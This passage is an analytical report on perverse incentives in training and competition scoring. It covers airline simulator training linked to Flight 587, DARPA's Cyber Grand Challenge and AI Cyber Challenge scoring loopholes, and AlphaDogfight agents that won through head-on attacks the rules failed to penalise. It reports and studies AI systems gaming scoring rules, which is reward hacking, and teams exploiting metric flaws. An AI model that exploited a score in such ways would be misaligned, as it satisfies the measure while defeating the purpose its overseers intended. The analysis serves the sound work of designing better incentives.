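American had taught the first officer to recover from upsets, such as extreme bank angles, in its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) describes one of the simulator exercises. The instructor told the pilot that the aircraft was taking off behind a heavy jet. The simulator then rolled the aircraft about 10 degrees one way, then past 90 degrees the other way. To make sure the aircraft rolled that far, American's engineers had programmed the simulator to ignore the rudder and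 the roll controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed. The simulator then restored control over 1.3 seconds.

The pilots did not know this, and the instructors urged them to react quickly. A pilot who pushed a pedal and felt nothing could reasonably push harder. Holding the controls at full deflection until they took effect helped shorten the recovery in the simulator, but it could be dangerous in an aircraft that responded immediately. The exercise also exaggerated the threat. Between 1988 and 1999, crews of large airliners who reported wake encounters usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60.

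American's classroom teaching was more careful. In a training video, an instructor told pilots to use the rudder smoothly and in small amounts. But pilots also learned in class that full rudder could be appropriate in extreme situations. In August 1997, representatives of Boeing, Airbus and the FAA jointly wrote to American that its programme overemphasised the rudder and that pilots should first try full aileron, the normal roll control. The airline added a warning to its video, but the first officer had already attended the classroom course.

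### How much the exercise contributed to Flight 587

The NTSB found that the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to overestimate the danger of wake turbulence, associate it with aggressive recoveries and learn control strategies that would have surprising results in flight. It attributed the fin's separation to his unnecessary and excessive rudder inputs, and named the design of the A300-600's rudder system and "elements of" American's training programme as contributing factors. The NTSB faulted training more strongly here than in the Colgan case, where it did not list stall training as a contributing factor.

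The board disagreed about the order of the two factors. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter to the FAA after the investigation, the board's staff had put the training first. Two board members voted against the change that put the rudder design first. That design made large rudder inputs easy. The NTSB found that the A300-600 had the lightest pedal forces of any large airliner it evaluated, and its pedals needed less movement as speed increased. American had not taught its pilots about that feature.

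A captain who had flown with the first officer on a Boeing 727 in 1997 recalled that he responded to a slight wake encounter with rapid, full rudder inputs in alternating directions. When questioned, the first officer insisted that the training programme had told him to use the rudder that way. This is unusually direct evidence that a pilot connected a habit with his training. But he took the classroom course in March 1997 and did not fly the simulator exercises until November, so he may have had the habit before the simulator could have taught it.

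Airbus and American Airlines each blamed the other. Learmount and Warwick, in *Safety board publishes study of 2001 American Airlines accident*, report that Airbus counted four cases of high sideways loads on A300-600s, all at American. The airline said that studies done for the safety board showed its training was irrelevant. Both companies had an interest in the answer, and the count of four means little unless we know how much of the world's A300-600 flying American did.

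The exercise was flawed because the simulator's controls did nothing when real ones would have worked. A different grading rule would not have corrected that, and there is no sign that examiners gave credit for using more rudder. In the stall checks, by contrast, pilots would still have learned to protect altitude because of the 100-foot limit, even if the simulator had been perfectly accurate up to the warning. American has since changed its exercise so that instructors put the aircraft into an unusual position, freeze the simulator while they discuss it, and then give the pilot working controls. They no longer mention a heavy jet.

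### The evidence for negative transfer

The NTSB's term for negative transfer is negative training, which it defines as training that leaves people performing worse than if they had had none. By this definition, an accident can make negative transfer plausible but can hardly prove it, because nobody knows how the same pilot would have flown without the training. (Whether exploits learned by AI models spread to other behaviour is easier to test, since researchers can train copies of a model with and without them.)

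Flight 587 is a better example than the Colgan crash. The exercise involved the same apparent threat as the flight, the control inputs that worked there resembled the ones that broke the aircraft, and the first officer had cited his training to justify similar inputs. In the Colgan crash, the captain's first action was worse than anything the training rewarded.

### More realistic simulators and unexpected stalls

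Simulators were still inaccurate in a full stall after the grading changed. The crew of the test flight that crashed in 1996 had practised stalls in a simulator that sank with its nose up, but in the air the plane suddenly rolled and its nose dropped. Investigators listed this mismatch among the contributing causes. In 1997 the NTSB asked the FAA to improve simulators, but the FAA replied that the necessary data would be expensive and dangerous to collect and might not be accurate.

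The simulator for the Q400 had similar limits. During the Colgan investigation, a pilot in the simulator deliberately pulled the nose up from 10 to 30 degrees after the stall warning. The stick pusher activated, but neither the other pilot nor the observers noticed, and the simulated aircraft recovered. The company that ran the simulator said that fighting the pusher would take the simulator outside the range it could represent. A pilot who practised this manoeuvre could have concluded that it was survivable.

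By then, NASA and Boeing had used wind tunnels to build a better model of a large airliner at high angles of attack. They checked it against flight tests and accident data, and it reproduced real stalls reasonably well. The FAA's 2008 simulator rules required some testing of stall behaviour, but only for newly approved simulators, and set no limits on pitch errors. The FAA later amended the rules to cover full stalls. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give their pilots practice in recovering from full stalls in a high-grade simulator. For other upsets, the FAA tells airlines to have their simulators evaluated before training and to teach instructors what simulation cannot reproduce.

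After Flight 587, the NTSB suggested that a simulator without motion, or even a simple computer display, might be safer for teaching pilots to recognise an upset. A moving simulator can feel convincing while getting the forces wrong, and pilots can then learn a false lesson from it more readily than from a screen they know is unrealistic.

Pilots must practice full stalls, but the FAA does not have examiners grade this practice. Pilots therefore have no score to chase, but airlines also have no formal result showing who struggled. The agency recommends surprising pilots in training, though it admits that surprise is hard to create and can teach the wrong thing if instructors handle it badly. It rules out surprise during checks, so pilots taking a check still know that a stall is coming, which was one of the NTSB's main complaints about the old training.

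The FAA bases its case for surprise in stall training on past accidents, and its guidance does not quantify the benefit. Real stalls are too rare for accident figures to show quickly how much surprise helps. A trial could give two groups of pilots the same number of practice stalls, announced for one group and unannounced for the other, and then test both with a surprise stall some months later. Researchers would need to record which way each pilot first moved the control column, because altitude loss alone could favour a pilot who was still holding the nose up.

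## Automated hacking contests and a score that rewarded inaction

In August 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven programs attacked and repaired software all day without human help. Human judges could not have kept up, so a formula scored the contest. According to two later calculations, a team that connected and then did nothing would have finished third and won $750,000.

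### The contest

More than 100 teams tried to reach the final, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Each built a system to search software for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that let an attacker crash a program, take control of it or read its secrets. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) helped design the scoring rules and describe them in *House Rules*. In the qualifying event, each system had 24 hours to work on 131 unfamiliar programs. It had to supply a repaired version of each program and could earn more points by crashing the original.

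In the final, the seven best systems each ran their own copies of the same services, small programs that answer requests over a network. DARPA introduced 82 services over 96 rounds. In each round, a system could submit attacks on its rivals' copies and repairs for its own. The organisers ran the submitted attacks themselves, and they let every team download its rivals' repaired programs to look for flaws the repairs had missed. They had commissioned every service with flaws built in, so they knew that each one was vulnerable.

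### Three scores multiplied together

For each service, a team earned

score = availability × security × evaluation

The organisers added these scores up over all services and, in the final, over all rounds.

Availability, scored from 0 to 1, measured whether the service still worked at a normal speed. The organisers tested whether each repaired program still functioned, compared its memory use and running time with the original's, and took the lower of the function and performance scores. Small slowdowns carried no penalty, but in the qualifying event a program that needed twice the memory or time scored 0. Security measured whether attacks on the service failed, and evaluation rewarded the team's own successful attacks.

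The designers knew that a team could easily make a service perfectly secure by replacing it with a program that does nothing. This earns nothing because the availability, security and evaluation scores are multiplied. If the scores from the final had been added instead, a team that switched a service off would have received 3 points (0 for availability, 2 for security and 1 for evaluation), the same as a team whose working service had been breached (1 for each). With multiplication, the first team gets 0 and the second gets 1.

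But a factor can block a strategy completely only if it can fall to zero. Both availability and security could fall to zero in the qualifying event. In the final, security's minimum was 1, so a breach at most halved a team's score for the service, while being offline for a round reduced it to zero.

### What doing nothing scored in each stage

In the qualifying event, the organisers had their own attack for every flaw they knew of. A repaired program that blocked none of these reference attacks got 0 for security. A program that blocked at least one got between 1 and 2, depending on how well it resisted the reference attacks and the attacks other teams had found. The designers insisted on reference attacks because they feared collusion. A team could otherwise have registered fake rivals and had them submit attacks it already knew how to block.

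A team that handed back the original program therefore scored 0. So did a team that only attacked.

In the final, the designers dropped the reference attacks because they expected attacks written for the original programs to stop working after the first round, as teams kept changing their programs. A team's security score was now 2 if no rival breached its service in a round and 1 if any rival did. Its evaluation score rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals it had breached. The table shows what simple strategies could earn if the service worked perfectly.

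| Strategy | Qualifying, per program | Final, per service and round |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and attack | 4 | Up to 4, but 0 in the round of a repair |
| Repair only | 2 | 2, but 0 in the round of a repair |
| Attack only | 0 | Up to 4, or half as much if breached |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2, or 1 if breached |

The zeros for repairs came from another new rule. When a team replaced a program, its service was offline for one round while rivals inspected the new version. The designers wanted to reflect the high cost of downtime in the real world and to stop teams from defending themselves by constantly swapping programs.

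### When a repair pays for itself

A round offline cost 2 points for a service that nobody was attacking, while a breach cost only 1 point per round. (Both figures assume that the team has no successful attacks of its own on that service. If it does, downtime costs more, because its attacks stop for the round too.)

Rivals breached only 20 of the 82 services (24.4%) during the final. Suppose a team repairs every service early and every repair works perfectly. If a breach would otherwise last L rounds, the average repair saves 0.244 × L points and loses 2. It raises the team's score only if L is greater than 2 ÷ 0.244, or about 8 rounds.

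Breaches did last longer than that. fuzyll (2016), a blogger who analysed DARPA's raw data, gives totals that imply 1,422 combinations of service and round, with a successful attack in 259 of them, or about 13 rounds for each breached service. On the official scale, which multiplied everything by 100, perfect early repairs to all 82 services would have lost 16,400 points and saved up to 25,900. So the rule left some reward for perfect early repair, but very little margin for repairs that came late, failed or slowed the service down.

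Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that it produced repairs for 78 services but had to withdraw 17 of the repairs, because ten broke the program and seven slowed it too much. Rivals still breached 12 of its services, the fewest for any team. The team lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

Shellphish had considered this loss of points beforehand but chose to repair everything because it expected rivals to breach about 70% of the services, roughly the share that had crashed in the qualifying event. At that rate, a perfect repair would have made up for the lost points in about three rounds.

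Teams would have lost fewer points by waiting for a breach before repairing a service. A breached service earns only 1 point, so taking it offline for a round loses 1 point instead of 2, and a good repair earns that back in the following round. However, it was difficult for teams to know when a breach had happened. The organisers told them when their programs crashed, but a crash did not necessarily mean an attack had succeeded.

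### How well an idle team would have done

After the contest, Team Shellphish calculated what it would have scored with other strategies. To be cautious, it assumed that once any team had been breached on a service, an unpatched copy of that service would be breached in every later round.

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair each service after attacking rivals on it | 271,506 | 1st |
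| Attack but never repair | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | 3rd |
| What Shellphish actually did | 254,452 | 3rd |

fuzyll counted breaches only in the rounds when an attack succeeded and got 258,500 for an idle team, also good enough for third.

Both calculations could overstate how well the idle team would have done. Some teams may have held back attacks that would have failed against their rivals' repaired programs but worked on unrepaired ones. Shellphish doubted that this happened often, because the winning team had repaired only ten programs. An idle team would also have been an easy target. Each extra successful attack on it could have added about 33 points to a rival's score, and the idle team's lead over the actual fourth-placed team was only 3,919 points. Its third place is therefore less certain than its approximate score.

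A crash in the winning system provided an accidental test of how inaction scored. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported that ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, led for most of the contest but crashed more than halfway through. It still won, with 270,042 points. In fuzyll's table of scores by round, Mayhem's score exactly equals the idle team's for 24 rounds in a row near the end. Over those rounds, Mayhem outscored five of its six rivals.

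Nobody entered with a plan to do nothing, so the perverse strategy in its pure form stayed hypothetical. But the same incentive changed what real teams did. In interviews after the final, some told the organisers that the cost of a repair had led them to postpone repairs and to avoid repairing any service twice. One team generally waited for evidence of a breach, which was sensible, but then never replaced the program again even if the repair had left the service unusable. (The team blamed a last-minute change to its code.)

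### Random attacks, slowed rivals and removed padding

Failed attacks carried no penalty, and a team could launch up to ten attacks per round at each rival service. A few teams therefore sent generic attacks whenever they had no working one. One team's attacks guessed at the secret data they were meant to steal, and one guess was right. The useless traffic could also hide real attacks and waste the time of rivals who tried to analyse it. But guessing hurt the team that tried it, because its system replaced a working attack with a guess at least twice.

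Another team's attacks kept the victim's processor busy after they had already scored. This slowed the victim's other services and could lower their availability. The designers had limited the number of attacks to stop teams from flooding each other with traffic, but they had not foreseen this method. Price and colleagues did not measure the damage, but Shellphish's experience suggests it could have been considerable, since services on the same machine affected each other. After Shellphish repaired one program in round 39, the measured performance of all its other repaired services fell sharply, and it withdrew every repair. Its score dropped from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next.

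The designers wanted teams to fix the specific mistake in a program instead of adding general defences to the whole program, which mask mistakes and usually use more memory and time. They penalised extra memory and time to encourage this. But the contest's programs were so small that even a modest repair could increase their memory or time use by a large percentage, so the organisers padded each program with a PDF file and a calculation that read it, neither of which the service needed. Teams could discover this in testing, remove the padding and use the freed memory and time for general defences. Many of the "repaired" programs used less memory or time than the originals.

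This was a simulation flaw, because real software rarely comes with a useless PDF that a repairer can delete. Shellphish also found that the organisers had compiled most programs without the usual optimisations, so it saved time by removing unnecessary instructions, which would help a real user. Both methods improved the same score, and the score did not show which method had improved it.

Several teams hid back doors in their repaired programs so that a rival who copied the repair would be open to attack. No customer would accept such a repair, but in the contest it protected a team's work from copying, and the scoring formula did not penalise it. The organisers had expected this tactic, and no team used a rival's back-doored program.

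Idle teams scored nothing in the qualifying event, but its scoring had another weakness. The organisers counted a program as breached if it crashed, so a team could avoid a breach by making the program exit instead. According to Team Shellphish, at least one team that qualified found the instruction where a program crashed and replaced it with an instruction to exit. Shellphish's own version exited only when a crash was about to happen. Exiting is safer than letting an attacker take control of the program, but it still lets an attacker shut down the service.

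### Could the designers have seen it coming?

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* argues against judging DARPA by the idle team's result, because it was a coincidence of the teams' scores. This is true of the exact placing, but the general risk that the scoring would reward inaction was easier to foresee.

Price and colleagues recommend testing a scoring rule before a contest on simple imagined teams: one that does nothing, one that only defends, one that only attacks, and one that plays a balanced or random game. These teams can expose problems in any scoring rule without real players. The designers had used this method themselves, and it led them to require that a program block at least one reference attack in the qualifying event and to add a significant penalty for replacing a service in the final.

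The second change discouraged constant replacement but made inaction more attractive. The designers' worked example for the final shows how they could have missed this. In it, one team does nothing, and if the other only defends, they tie at 2 each. The tie depends on leaving out the round of downtime. With that included, the defender falls behind and catches up only if enough attacks arrive. The designers chose good test strategies, but they needed to include everything that lowered a team's score and then vary how often attacks succeeded.

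fuzyll defends the design in another way. A do-nothing team would have scored well because the attackers were weak, and stronger systems would make inaction less profitable. This is correct, since an idle team breached on every service in every round would have scored only 142,200. But the organisers knew that all 82 services were vulnerable, and they still gave an idle team full marks for security on the 62 that no rival managed to breach.

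Bringing back the reference attacks would have addressed this, as both fuzyll and the designers suggest. The designers dropped them because they would stop working once teams changed their programs, but that reason does not apply to a team that never changes anything. However, a superficial change might defeat a known attack without fixing the flaw. Shellphish had relied on this in the qualifying event, where rearranging a program's memory was often enough. The final would have needed both reference attacks and attacks by rivals, who would look for the flaws that superficial repairs left behind.

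The organisers could also have penalised only the second and later repairs to each service. That would have kept most of the penalty for constant swapping, but teams would have had less reason to check a first repair carefully.

### Secret and published metrics

DARPA told the finalists what it would measure but not exactly how it would turn memory use and running time into a score, partly to stop teams from gaming the measurements. To learn how their repairs would score, teams had to practise against a "sparring partner", an automated opponent that connected to their systems at unannounced times. A session usually lasted about 30 minutes, or five rounds.

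Price and colleagues concluded that the secrecy had been a mistake. Penalties for memory and time can encourage better repairs only if teams understand what the organisers are measuring, and some teams had modelled this incorrectly. Shellphish's own measurements differed from DARPA's by about 10%, so it gave up testing its repairs for performance during the final. Fewer than 2% of repairs had broken a program or slowed it badly in its earlier tests, but it had to withdraw 22% in the final.

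The availability measurements were also noisy. All teams should have had the same availability in the first round of each service, before anyone could have changed the service, but Shellphish averaged 0.982 and the luckiest team averaged 0.999. Shellphish estimated that swapping the two teams' luck would have shifted their relative scores by 3.2%, more than the gap between second and third place.

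Keeping the performance formula secret did not prevent padding, the main trick it might have stopped, because teams discovered it by experimenting. The argument for secrecy is that a published formula shows players exactly what to exploit, but in this contest secrecy mostly harmed teams that were trying to make good repairs. Publishing the formula would not have solved the problem of inaction, though. Shellphish knew how much a repair would lower its score and chose badly because it overestimated its rivals.

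### The AI Cyber Challenge and its penalty for errors

DARPA was much more open about the scoring of a later contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. It released draft rules for public comment in December 2023 and revised them the following March, according to the change log in DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024). Months before the final, it also published the full scoring formula for that round.

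The contestants' systems used large language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software, most of them flaws that the organisers had planted. Seven teams reached the final. They no longer attacked each other, and repairs caused no downtime. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives the score for each challenge as

accuracy multiplier × (discovery + repair + assessment + bundles)

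A team earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw existed, up to 6 for a repair and up to 1 for judging whether a reported flaw was real. It could gain or lose up to 7 by bundling related findings, depending on whether it linked them correctly. Proofs, repairs and assessments lost value over time, down to half at the deadline.

Because the organisers added these components together, a team could score for repairs alone, and an idle team scored 0. A repair that disabled the software also scored 0, because repairs had to pass tests of the software's normal functions. DARPA thus kept the protection against trivial defences without multiplying security by availability.

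The multiplier discouraged guessing, which had been free in 2016. If r is the share of a team's submissions on a challenge that were accurate, then

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A team with 90% accuracy loses almost nothing. At 50% accuracy, it loses 0.5⁴, or about 6% of its score for that challenge. At 40% it loses 0.6⁴, or about 13%, and at 20% it loses about 41%.

The fourth power makes the penalty for a first mistake very small. If a team has four accurate submissions worth 16 points and no errors, one wrong repair would reduce its accuracy to 80% but lose it less than 0.03 points, while a correct one would add 6. Submitting a repair is therefore worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of working. If the team has already made six errors, a seventh would lose it about 0.55 points, so the next repair needs about an 8% chance of success to be worth submitting. The rule thus allows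 some speculation but penalizes large numbers of wrong guesses.

DARPA also chose not to count two kinds of submission as errors. A repair that failed the functional tests earned no points but did not reduce a team's accuracy, because developers routinely revise repairs after seeing test results. Extra proofs of the same flaw were also exempt, which left a small gap in the scoring. After one team's system failed, its only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. These did not lower the team's multiplier, but they would have burdened a volunteer maintaining the software.

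The guide stated that the formula might contain loopholes and prohibited teams from exploiting the formula without fixing vulnerabilities. It also ruled out "Superman defenses", such as preventing errors in how a program frees memory by never freeing any. Organisers could audit submissions and disqualify teams, and they encouraged teams to ask beforehand about any strategy they were unsure of. Publishing a formula is less risky when people can still reject a submission that satisfies it in an absurd way.

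### What teams did in response

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and results. Every team tried to remove duplicates before submitting proofs, and four calculated the smallest set of repairs that would cover all the flaws they had found. Most retested each repair before submitting it, often against more attacks than they had used to develop it, partly because a new rule required repairs to withstand the crashing inputs found by all teams.

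Three teams were willing to submit repairs for flaws they had not proved, but they limited the number and delayed submitting them. One waited at least 45 minutes and considered its earlier success rate, another waited until half the time had passed, and the third waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. The delay lowered a repair's value but gave the teams more time to find evidence.

The penalty changed the final ranking. The team from the company Theori led the team from Trail of Bits before the multiplier was applied, but lost 16.3 points to it and finished third, 8.7 points behind. Second place paid $3 million and third $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025). The accuracy figures suggest the ranking was reasonable. About 20 of Theori's 63 counted repairs were correct, compared with about 19 of Trail of Bits' 24. To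 get roughly the same number of good repairs, a maintainer would have had to reject about 43 bad ones from Theori but only about 5 from Trail of Bits.

In April, May and June 2025, before the scored round, DARPA held three compulsory rounds that did not count. They used separate challenges under similar conditions, and each team received its system's data afterwards. Trail of Bits used this feedback to refine its system, according to its *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025). Such rounds let organisers see how teams respond to a scoring rule while there is still time to change it. They also give teams a reason to experiment, though a team that finds a loophole has an incentive to save it for the scored round.

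Some faults remained after the trial rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in final scores to systems that broke down, and they suspect that one very large project, needing about a terabyte of disk space, stopped two of the leading teams. As in 2016, the score partly measured whether a system kept running. This time, however, a system that stopped also stopped earning points, so the team that stayed active throughout won by a wide margin.

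Automatic tests also continued to pass some bad repairs. Zhang and colleagues later ran two general-purpose repair agents on the software flaws from the contest and had experts examine every repair that passed all the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 repairs from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others subtly changed what the software did.

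## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the head-on gun attack

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other and then against a human pilot. The winning agent, from a small company, Heron Systems, relied on flying straight at its opponent and shooting first. The US Air Force forbids its pilots to practise this attack, but the contest's rules favoured it.

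### The contest and its damage rule

DARPA wanted to know whether AI could learn to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. This was a first step towards AI that pilots would trust to fly alongside them. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and the practice opponents (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams entered, ranging from small companies to Lockheed Martin. After trials against APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams fought each other, and the best four went on to a knockout tournament.

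Each aircraft's "gun" was an invisible cone that extended from its nose, one degree to either side of straight ahead. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside its opponent's cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, give the formula, where d is the distance in feet:

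damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate is 0.4 at 2,000 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it went below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Pope and colleagues do not state the starting health. If it was 1, an agent that held its opponent in the cone at 1,000 feet would destroy it in 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 seconds.

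### Why attacking head-on paid

The formula ignored direction, so a hit from in front counted as much as one from behind. Getting behind an opponent usually takes a long turning fight. In the knockout rounds the two aircraft started on equal terms, and their first chance to score came at the merge, when they first flew at each other.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of v feet per second, and one keeps perfect aim from 3,000 feet down to 500. The damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1, so it averages 0.5, and the pass lasts 2500/v seconds:

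total damage = 0.5 × 2500/v = 1250/v

At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, or about 370 knots for each aircraft, the total damage is exactly 1. If health started at 1, a single well-aimed pass could destroy an undamaged opponent. This fits the final, where Lockheed's agent usually did not survive the first exchange.

Aiming well was easier in the simulation than it would be in the air. The software gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. The cone had unlimited ammunition and did damage instantly, whereas real shells take time to arrive. Close passes also carried no penalty. Pope and colleagues list only gunfire and the floor as ways to lose, although an aircraft that kept attacking down to 500 feet at that speed would have had 0.4 seconds to avoid a collision. As in the *Traveller* tournaments, a win with almost no health left counted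 as a full win, and both sides started the next fight undamaged.

Human pilots train under stricter limits. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), a manual of training rules, generally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. Pilots must also stop any gun attack within 9,000 feet if the aspect angle exceeds 135 degrees. The aspect angle is 0 degrees directly behind the target and 180 degrees head-on. The contest's gun reached only 3,000 feet, so every head-on hit would have broken this rule in a training flight. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* that both aircraft in the match between the AI and a human pilot "were violating routinely" the limits on distance and angle.

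### Sixteen to four, then five to nil

Heron's agent, Falco, beat Lockheed's 16–4 in the final and then beat the human pilot 5–0. The pilot, call sign Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. DeMay and colleagues attribute Falco's wins to accurate forward gun attacks and "quick kills at the merge".

Five fights are a small sample. An agent that won 55% of the time would win five in a row about once in twenty tries. But Lockheed's agent also beat the pilot 5–0, so the result probably wasn't luck. The pilot flew with a virtual-reality headset and replica controls, though he was spared the physical strain of hard turns.

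In the fifth fight, Banger survived the early merges and took the fight down towards the floor. This was sensible, because Heron's agents had hit the floor in almost half of defensive situations in earlier trials, as its lead developer, Ben Bell, told Aviation Week. Heron had since concentrated on eliminating these crashes, and Falco stayed above the floor and won.

The floor and the 500-foot separation are both safety limits, but only the floor affected the score, so Heron had a strong reason to teach its agent about the floor and none to teach it about separation.

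Falco lost one in five of its fights against Lockheed's agent in the final. A pilot with the same chance of dying in each fight would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Most human opponents would be less dangerous than Lockheed's agent, but few air forces would train pilots to take that risk when they could avoid it.

### How reward terms made agents aggressive or conservative

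Lockheed's agent switched between three policies, each trained with its own reward function. Hits were too rare for an untrained agent to learn from, so the team added intermediate rewards, such as one for pointing at the opponent. One policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent. The other two, the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter", earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, so they also learned to attack head-on.

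The two shooters differed mainly in how their rewards changed with distance. The table compares the contest's damage rate with each shooter's reward for having the opponent in its sights, calculated from the formulas that Pope and colleagues published.

| Distance (feet) | Contest damage per second | Aggressive reward | Conservative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
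| 1,200 | 0.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The aggressive shooter went for close, damaging shots that could leave it open to a counterattack. The conservative shooter tried to keep an attacking position even if its shots did little damage. Against Lockheed's more aggressive test agents, the conservative shooter averaged 28 wins per 100 fights and the aggressive shooter averaged 19. Against the more defensive agents, both averaged 22. Results also depended on the starting positions, and the aggressive shooter did better in fights that began head-to-head.

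Both rewards almost disappear at 800 feet, where the contest's damage rate was still rising as the aircraft got closer. In the final, Lockheed's agent seemed to break off its attacks inside about 800 feet to prepare for the next exchange, while Falco kept closing in. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits than Falco, but from farther away, so each hit did less damage.

Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this. They had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the agent more practice at shooting, which made a good position worth more than in a short contest fight. Another possible cause is in their formulas. At 800 feet, the aggressive shooter earned 0.04 for having the opponent in its sights and lost about 3.8 for being in the opponent's sights, so turning away was the better choice. The reward for switching between policies had the same gap at short range. By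 the calculation above, an agent that stops shooting at 800 feet gives up about 23% of the damage from a full pass. That could easily decide an even exchange, and Falco often finished these fights with little health left.

The Lockheed team argues that its agent could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters and head-on attacks are not feasible. The argument is reasonable, although Lockheed lost and has an interest in making it. The contest showed which agent won more fights under its rules, but a squadron might prefer the agent that turned away from head-on attacks as a wingman.

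### What a league of 102 opponents protects against

Heron trained Falco for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents with different reward functions, control methods and neural network designs. Bell credited the league with Falco's ability to beat any opponent it met.

An agent that always faces the same opponent can learn a trick that works only on that opponent. In a varied league, such a trick wins a few fights but loses many others, so training discourages it. Falco's match with Banger was a fair test of this, because Falco had never trained against him and could not learn during the event. Banger could learn during the event, and he lost even after changing his tactics.

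The league could not protect against a fault in the rules, because all 102 agents flew in the same simulator with the same damage formula, and none of them could penalize Falco for a near-collision. If a tactic exploits the rules and works against everyone, a larger league gives the agent more practice at it. Adding cautious opponents might even reinforce the tactic, because when an opponent turns away from a head-on pass, the agent learns that pressing on works.

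Heron would have had to vary the rules as well as the opponents to find such a fault. For example, it could have made collisions fatal in some fights or given the agents slightly wrong positions in others. Lockheed's team planned to add imperfect information and varied simulator conditions in later work, mainly to prepare its agents for real aircraft.

### An artefact, or a shot that pilots had learned to avoid?

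The attack probably succeeded largely because it took place in a simulation. A real pilot must judge the opponent's position by eye and from imperfect sensors, and a small error matters when the cone is only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet. A pilot who wins a head-on exchange may also fly into the wreckage. Sandboxx, a military news site, reported that Falco would ["practically play chicken"](S26) with its opponents and might be too aggressive to make a reasonable wingman.

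But pilots' dislike of the attack is weak evidence against it, because their training rules exist to prevent accidents in peacetime. The U.S. Navy training manual *Air Combat Maneuvering* describes the 500-foot separation as a safety rule for training and says that in the real world pilots must consider their adversary. Banger told Aviation Week that following such rules had built habits an AI could exploit. If so, the safety rules caused some negative transfer, as the altitude standard in stall training may have done. He also said that in combat he would "love to have" an autonomous aircraft take the head-on shot.

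No pilot dies if an uncrewed aircraft loses, so the head-on attack could be a useful discovery for a designer of cheap combat drones. It could still be a perverse strategy for someone teaching an AI to fly beside people. The AlphaDogfight result is closer to the second case because DARPA's stated aim was to build pilots' trust.

A rerun of the final with fatal collisions and noisy sensors would help show how much of the advantage was real. If agents trained under those conditions still attacked head-on and won, pilots would have good reason to study the tactic. DARPA does not seem to have published such a comparison. Fatal collisions alone might not change much, since an agent could fire until 500 feet and then turn away in the remaining fraction of a second.

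### Training rules as requirements on the X-62A

The trials prepared for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which put AI agents in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). In September 2023 it fought a human-piloted F-16, at first defensively and then nose to nose. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is presumably their combined speed.

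This time the agents had to obey the training rules. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense One that trust meant achieving the dogfight's objectives while following pilots' established norms.

An agent can make up for a penalty by winning more often. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a dangerously close pass raises the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. A penalty of 0.1 for the close pass still leaves the agent 0.2 points better off on average. A penalty of 0.4 would deter this pass but might not deter one that gained more. If violating a requirement disqualifies the agent from flying, no number of wins can make up for it. But disqualification influences only the developers, who decide which agents to submit. The agent still learns from a reward function, so the developers have to find a way to train it to comply.

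Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, says the criteria for stopping a fight included coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft or dropping below 10,000 feet, both stricter than the general limits for human pilots. Agents also had to score kills in more than 90% of the fights they started with an advantage and be killed in fewer than 10% of those they started on the defensive. In early flights, test pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training. The company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures.

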